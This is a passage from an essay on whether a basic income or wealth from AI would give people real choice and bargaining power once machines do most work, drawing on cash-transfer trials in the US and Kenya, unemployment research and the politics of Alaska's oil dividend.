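Gulf citizens are a closer precedent for people living on AI wealth, with machines doing the work that migrants do in the Gulf. The arrangement would be hard to copy, because Kuwait has more than 60,000 barrels of proven oil reserves for each of its roughly 1.5 million citizens. Countries that own few machines might resemble Nepal or Bangladesh, whose migrants send part of their Gulf wages home to their families. If robots did that work, the families would lose the money and have no claim on the state that owned the robots.

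Domar linked serfdom to a shortage of workers, so its history mostly suggests the opposite outcome for AGI, which would make workers plentiful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that employers have little reason to coerce people whose work is worth almost nothing. That would protect people from forced labour but would not provide them with a living, much as peasants in Domar's account could be free and still have no free land to farm.

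Pensioners are the best precedent for voters continuing to support people who do not work, but they are a minority with working relatives and taxpayers on their side. In an automated democracy, people without work could be the majority, so they would have more votes than pensioners have now. But they could not strike to back up their votes, and they would depend on officials, police and soldiers, or the AI systems that replaced those workers, to carry out the majority's decisions.

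## Whether income without work leaves people with choice

A payment can keep people alive without giving them much say over their lives, as the woman on the estate found. Supporters of a basic income expect it to give people real choice as well. Several trials have tested parts of this claim, but all of them involved people who could still find work.

### What people did with the money

In the most detailed American trial, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. OpenResearch ran the study, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund it. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

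Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Their labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower, and their partners also cut their hours. In the September 2025 revision, household earnings fell by about 29 cents for each dollar of payment, so families kept most of the gain. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. According to Futurism, they spent about $310 more a month, mostly on rent, food and transport. The Decoder reports that the largest percentage increase was in money they gave to other people, which rose by 26 per cent.

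Their wellbeing also improved in the first year, but by the second it was back at the level of the comparison group. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among parents, whose stress fell in the first year and then returned.

Trials with smaller payments have had mixed results. Vivalt and colleagues cite two in which researchers found no effect on employment. One paid $400 a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and the other pays low-income mothers $333 a month for six years. In Compton, California, recipients of about $450 a month earned moderately less.

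The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages $0.75 a day for 12 years, starting in 2018. That is $22.50 a month, below the $33 that GiveDirectly gives as the country's extreme-poverty line. People in 80 other villages received the same daily amount for only two years, those in 71 villages received about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report the results after about two years in *Universal Basic Income*. Two of these researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

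People in the 12-year villages did not work less in total, but they did less farm work for wages and more work for themselves, often in small shops. The number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter, and their net revenues nearly doubled. People ate more protein and were less depressed. But they also felt less in control of their lives than people in villages without payments, a result Banerjee and colleagues find puzzling. They may in fact have had less control, because a large part of their income now depended on a decision by a foreign charity.

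Later results from Kenya are encouraging but don't yet answer the long-run question. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reported that the payments reduced hunger during the pandemic but did not replace all the income people lost. In June 2026, GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* reported that recipients in another Kenyan programme were spending about 12 per cent more than similar households up to seven years later. Those were one-off grants, and the researchers have not yet published the figures.

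Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer than any trial. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no fall in employment, though more people worked part-time. They suggest that Alaskans spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less.

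That explanation would fail if machines filled the new jobs, and the other findings have similar limits. The Kenyan shopkeepers prospered because their neighbours had money to spend and no AI-run supplier undercut them. The Americans knew when their payments would stop, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs, but the fall in their earnings still grew over the three years. Most of these payments were too small to live on. The money came from donors or an oil fund, in economies that still needed workers. As OpenResearch's *Key Findings* points out, the American payments did not come from the government, so the trial could not test what happens when people depend on the state for everything.

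### What people lose besides pay

People who lose their jobs usually lose money too, which makes it hard to tell which harms come from being without work itself. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also very poor, so hunger and worry could explain much of their apathy.

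Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) separated the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income, using a German survey that interviewed the same people every year. Men who became unemployed grew much less satisfied with their lives, and the loss of income accounted for only a small part of the fall. In an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh were given paid work and others were given about the same money without having to work. The work improved wellbeing far more than the money did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to carry on for a time without pay. However, people in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the gap might be smaller among people with hobbies, friends and freedom to travel.

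Retirement generally isn't as bad for people as unemployment, which suggests that being without work isn't harmful in itself. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became clearly more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects retired people to work, so those who had been unemployed no longer feel they are failing. Consistent with this, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment in Britain hurt people less when more of those around them were out of work.

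This is fairly good news for an automated economy, in which being without a job would be normal. But most pensioners worked for decades and feel they have earned their rest, which weakens the comparison. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found that Germans who retired by choice were about as satisfied as before, while those forced to retire became less satisfied. People who lost their jobs to AI at 30 would have more in common with those forced to retire.

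Even if everyone adjusted happily, they might still lack choice. The unemployed Germans who retired moved to a status they were more comfortable with, but they gained no new options. Sen's objection to using contentment as the measure applies here too.

### Turning down bad work

Van Parijs argues that people should have a basic income so that they can refuse a boss. Tomas Vargas, who received $500 a month in an earlier trial in Stockton, California, gives an example in WBUR's *The results are in on America's largest universal income experiment* (2024). He worked part-time for a delivery company and was afraid to take a day off to interview elsewhere. Once he had paid his bills, he could take the risk.

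His experience was not typical of the larger American trial. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, and they could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients who were out of work could afford to wait for a better job, and they stayed out 0.8 months longer on an average of 7.8, but most didn't find one.

The evidence from poorer countries is more favourable. Wages for hired workers rose as Kenyan villagers stopped labouring on other people's farms, though Banerjee and colleagues think they rose mainly because the villages had more money to spend. In a pilot in the Peruvian Amazon that paid nearly £2 a day, the share of people leaving home for temporary, often badly paid work fell from 43 to 18 per cent, according to Down To Earth's *How £2 a day is helping Indigenous communities protect Peru’s Amazon rainforest*. The pilot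 had only 211 participants, and other changes over the two years may have contributed to the fall.

A secure income also helps people refuse people other than employers, such as a partner. GiveDirectly pays each adult separately, so a Kenyan woman who leaves her partner keeps her payments. A secure income would still have this benefit under full automation. People with enough to live on could move to another town, look after a parent or write novels, whether or not anyone wanted to hire them. Those who now do dull or dangerous work because they have to would gain a great deal of freedom.

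Being able to refuse an employer would matter less once few employers were hiring. People's income would instead come from a government, a fund or a company, and they couldn't refuse the payer's terms without losing what they lived on. A basic income gives people something to fall back on when they deal with anyone except the payer.

### Work as a bargaining chip

Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a short statement of the intelligence curse, describes work as most people's "primary bargaining chip". The argument depends on people being able to withhold their work. Suppose a bus company makes a profit of $2,000 a day, and its drivers ask for a combined raise of $200 a day. A ten-day strike would cost the company $20,000, as much as the raise would cost over 100 days, so the company has a reason to agree even if its managers don't care about the drivers. If the buses drove themselves,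 the same people could stay at home for a year without costing the company anything.

People who live on a basic income have little they can withhold from whoever pays them. Refusing to spend the money would be a weak threat, because if the state taxes the owners of AI firms and gives the proceeds to the public, the owners get that money back only by selling goods. If the public stops buying, the owners as a group can keep the goods. People would therefore have to rely on voting, going to court or using force, and AI-run policing could make force hopeless.

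This argument somewhat overstates how much bargaining power work gives people today. A single driver, like the builder in the Gulf, is easy to replace, so only a strike by many drivers would put pressure on the company. Children, full-time carers and many disabled people have no paid work to withhold, yet they often receive support, though a large working population pays for it, as it does for pensions.

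Time argues that people should own AI and other capital, so that they still have something others want. Some assets would give them more leverage than others. A small shareholder who sells her shares in protest takes nothing away from the company, because somebody else buys them. But a million people who each own computers the company needs can switch them off together. Land might give its owners similar leverage, as long as nobody could take it from them.

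### How Alaska's dividend shrank

Alaska is a useful test of how well votes and courts protect a payment. Since 1982 the state has paid a dividend from the earnings of a fund in which it saves part of its oil income. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't mention the dividend (Fortune, 2023). An ordinary law contains a formula for the amount, which the state followed until 2015, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026).

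In 2016, after a crash in oil prices, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto, ruling that the payment needs an appropriation every year whatever the formula says. An appropriation is a vote to spend a particular sum. Since then, residents have received much less than the formula would give them:

| Year | Under the formula | Paid | Proportion paid |
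|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,300 | $1,100 | 48% |
| 2025 | $3,900 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | $3,800 | $1,200 | 32% |

The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). KMXT (2025) reports that the 2025 payment was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation. The 2026 payment includes $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

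Alaska still had money, with a fund worth $83 billion in 2025 (Fortune (2025)), but lawmakers wanted the earnings for other things. The full dividend for 2026 would have cost $2.4 billion, while the state usually has $6 or $7 billion a year to spend freely, according to KTOO's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026). KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports that a leading senator asked whether people wanted schools that weren't falling apart or large dividend cheques. That is a reasonable question, and Alaskans did get public services in exchange for the smaller dividend.

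Lawmakers could have paid for schools by taxing high earners or oil companies instead. Economists compare cuts in the dividend to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from the poor. The difference in 2026 was $2,600, which is 13 per cent of income for someone living on $20,000 a year and about 1 per cent for someone on $200,000. Alaska has no income tax that would take more from the richer person.

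Voters could object to the cut at elections, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised to restore the full dividend. They re-elected him in 2022. But an Alaskan governor may reduce or delete a budget item, not increase one (Alaska Public Media (2025)). Walker had therefore been able to halve the payment on his own, while Dunleavy needed the legislature to restore it. In April 2026 the full dividend reached the floor of the state House before three Republicans joined the majority to remove it, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

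Voters have still had some influence over the dividend. Must Read Alaska, a conservative news site, observes in *Politicized?* that recent dividends have been higher in election years. Part of the reason is that wars raised oil prices in 2022 and 2026. No legislature has abolished the dividend in more than 40 years, but voters have been much better at keeping it than at keeping it from shrinking. The dividend was never more than a supplement to wages, and a family that lived entirely on such a payment could not have absorbed a cut of two-thirds.

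### Making a payment harder to withdraw

Governor Dunleavy has proposed putting the dividend in the constitution. Each year the state could draw at most 5 per cent of the fund's value, and half of that would go to residents. On a fund of $83 billion, the draw would be about $4 billion and the residents' half about $2 billion, or some $3,200 each. Lawmakers could later change this only with a two-thirds majority in both houses and the approval of voters. Adopting the amendment requires the same, which is one reason it has not been adopted.

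A constitutional payment would compare with the present arrangement, and with assets that people own themselves, as follows:

| | Yearly appropriation | Constitutional entitlement | Individually owned assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to stop the income | A smaller budget item, or a veto | A constitutional amendment, or a government that ignores the constitution | A law that seizes or heavily taxes the assets |
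| How it can shrink anyway | Lawmakers spend the money elsewhere | The fund does badly, or inflation erodes a fixed sum | Prices fall, or the owner sells |
| What a person can do about it | Vote | Vote, or sue | Vote, sue, or live on other assets |

The entitlement is more secure than the appropriation in a country whose government obeys its courts, but lawmakers couldn't divert the money even if the schools really were collapsing. The entitlement also offers little protection from rulers who suspend the constitution, as Kuwait's emir partly did in 2024.

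Income from assets that people own does not depend on the yearly vote. If Alaska had divided its fund among the more than 600,000 people who receive the dividend, each would have had about $130,000. A 5 per cent return on that would have paid more than the full dividend does. But the state would have lost the largest source of money for its schools and roads. Some people would have spent their share within a few years, and children born later would have started with nothing unless their parents saved for them.

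Ownership is also less secure when one organisation keeps the records. In late 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion, about a month after the president proposed it. The savers had accounts in their own names, but a few pension companies held the money, so the government could take it with a single law. The savers were promised a state pension in return. To take the same amount in houses and fields, officials would have had to go to each owner separately.

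Small owners may not be safe just because they hold property under the same laws as the rich, who might be expected to resist any precedent for seizing it. In the Argentine case, the government took the pension accounts and left most other property alone.
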